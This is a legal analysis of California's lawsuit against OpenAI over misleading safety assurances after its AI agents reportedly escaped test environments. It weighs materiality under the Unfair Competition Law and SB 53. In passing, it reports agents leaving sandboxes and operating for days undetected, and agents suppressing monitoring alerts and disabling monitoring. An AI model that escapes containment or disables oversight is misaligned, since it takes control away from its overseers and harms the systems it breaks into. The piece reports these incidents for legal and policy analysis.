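OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes the last point, accusing OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information,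 blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Pusateri's reply is mostly about what OpenAI did after July. It may help the company resist a court order to change its practices, but it does not answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading. Other companies may have the same problem, but that would not make OpenAI's description of its own monitoring accurate.

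The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter. Nonprofits filed a separate suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show they lost money or property.

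### What the state has to prove

The caption of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, and Boone and Johnson don't mention an SB 53 claim in their reports.

SB 53 could still play a role. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base its claim on a violation of another statute, and a complaint's caption need not list every such statute. If the state relied on SB 53's ban on false statements, it would have to prove that OpenAI violated that ban, including that the statement was material.

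The state can avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law itself.

| | Deceptive statements under the Unfair Competition Law | False statements under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any part of the business | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework |
| Importance | The statement must be likely to deceive members of the public | The statement must be "materially" false or misleading |
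| Honest and reasonable mistake | No stated exception | Excused |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation |

Section 17200, the main provision of the Unfair Competition Law, does not contain the word "material". A statement's importance is still relevant, because a trivial error is unlikely to deceive a reasonable member of the audience, and the California Supreme Court used a materiality test in *Kwikset*, a private suit. The Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement, but it is less clear how much separate evidence of its importance he needs.

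Suppose a developer says it monitors every test when it monitors 98 percent of them, and the other 2 percent involve harmless models. The statement misleads people, so the state could at least begin to argue deception under the Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, the developer would have a good argument that the unmonitored 2 percent would not change an informed reader's view of the danger. The two laws would differ little for a serious error, such as a monitoring system that did not work at all.

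The lower penalty may not matter much either, because a court can count many violations, as in the surgical mesh case. The state also wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky. Even if the state loses on every statement, it could still win on a public nuisance claim, which concerns the danger OpenAI created, not what the company said about it.

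### An incident outside the reporting rule

SB 53 may have been a poor fit for other reasons. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The duty to report a loss of control applies when it results in death or injury, and the harm here was to computer systems. Senator Wiener, the law's author, told the same news site that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

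If the state sued OpenAI over its assurances under SB 53, the company could use this gap to argue that a break-in that hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage is an ordinary cybersecurity problem. On that view, a sentence about test environments is not about catastrophic risk.

That argument is mistaken because the bans depend on what the company was talking about. What happened in the incident matters for the reporting rule. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of losing control of a model, if the resulting harm could be large enough. A developer that says it keeps dangerous experimental models in a secure environment is describing how it manages that risk, even if the first model to get out does little damage. The argument is stronger for a statement about a product's security, such as the one in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card that its coding agents are intended to work in "isolated,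 secure environments". That passage mainly concerns customers' files and network access.

### Whether OpenAI's assurances were material

The state says OpenAI misled both its customers and the public, who would have different reasons to care. A hospital deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its records would want to know how well the company controls them. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has less reason to think about test environments, though she may also depend on that hospital. Under SB 53, an informed outsider would care even if they didn't use the product.

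OpenAI's best defense may be that its assurances were too general. "Robust monitoring" is close to puffery, and no company can promise that a test environment is impossible to escape. As in the BP case, an accident does not prove that the company lied about managing the risk. The state's answer is that it relies on more than the escape. If OpenAI learned about a days-long attack from the victim, that is evidence about its monitoring.

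"Constant oversight" would be easier to test than "robust monitoring", if OpenAI used those words or something close to them, because the company's records should show whether a person or software was watching the relevant sessions. But a monitor could run constantly and still be bad at detecting problems. The phrase might then be literally true but misleading, since most people would assume that oversight includes a reasonable chance of spotting an attack. The complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, so the court will need the original sentences and their dates to decide what each one promised.

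The public already knew something about the weaknesses. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it disclosed that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and could not prevent harm. OpenAI could argue that anyone who read that disclosure would not have taken "robust" to mean that OpenAI could stop a model while it was causing harm.

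That point is reasonable for specialists, but it has limits. The card describes monitoring of staff who used Codex in standard ways, while the lawsuit concerns tests of experimental models. A warning that AI might carry out cyberattacks also does not disclose that the company's own agents have already escaped. OpenAI's later disclosures could not correct what people believed before July. In October, for example, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

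The state's strongest argument starts from its allegation that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards from models during experiments. If so, the test environment and the monitoring were the main protections between those models and everyone else. A reader who learned that agents could leave the environment and operate for days before the company noticed would think the danger considerably greater. On those facts, a specific claim that the environment was secure or that someone was always watching would very probably be material under either law.

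The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were run, how serious the incidents were, and how many came before the assurances. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would be alarming, but 80 in ten million would suggest that the protections usually worked. An incident in September cannot show that a statement was false in March, though it may reveal a weakness that already existed then.

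The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the early signs, and under SB 53 it would matter a great deal which of the two happened. If staff missed the signs despite careful monitoring, the good-faith exception might protect an assurance they made at the time. If they saw the signs and ignored them, it would be hard to call any later assurance reasonable. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state could win either way, as long as the assurance was likely to deceive the people who heard it.
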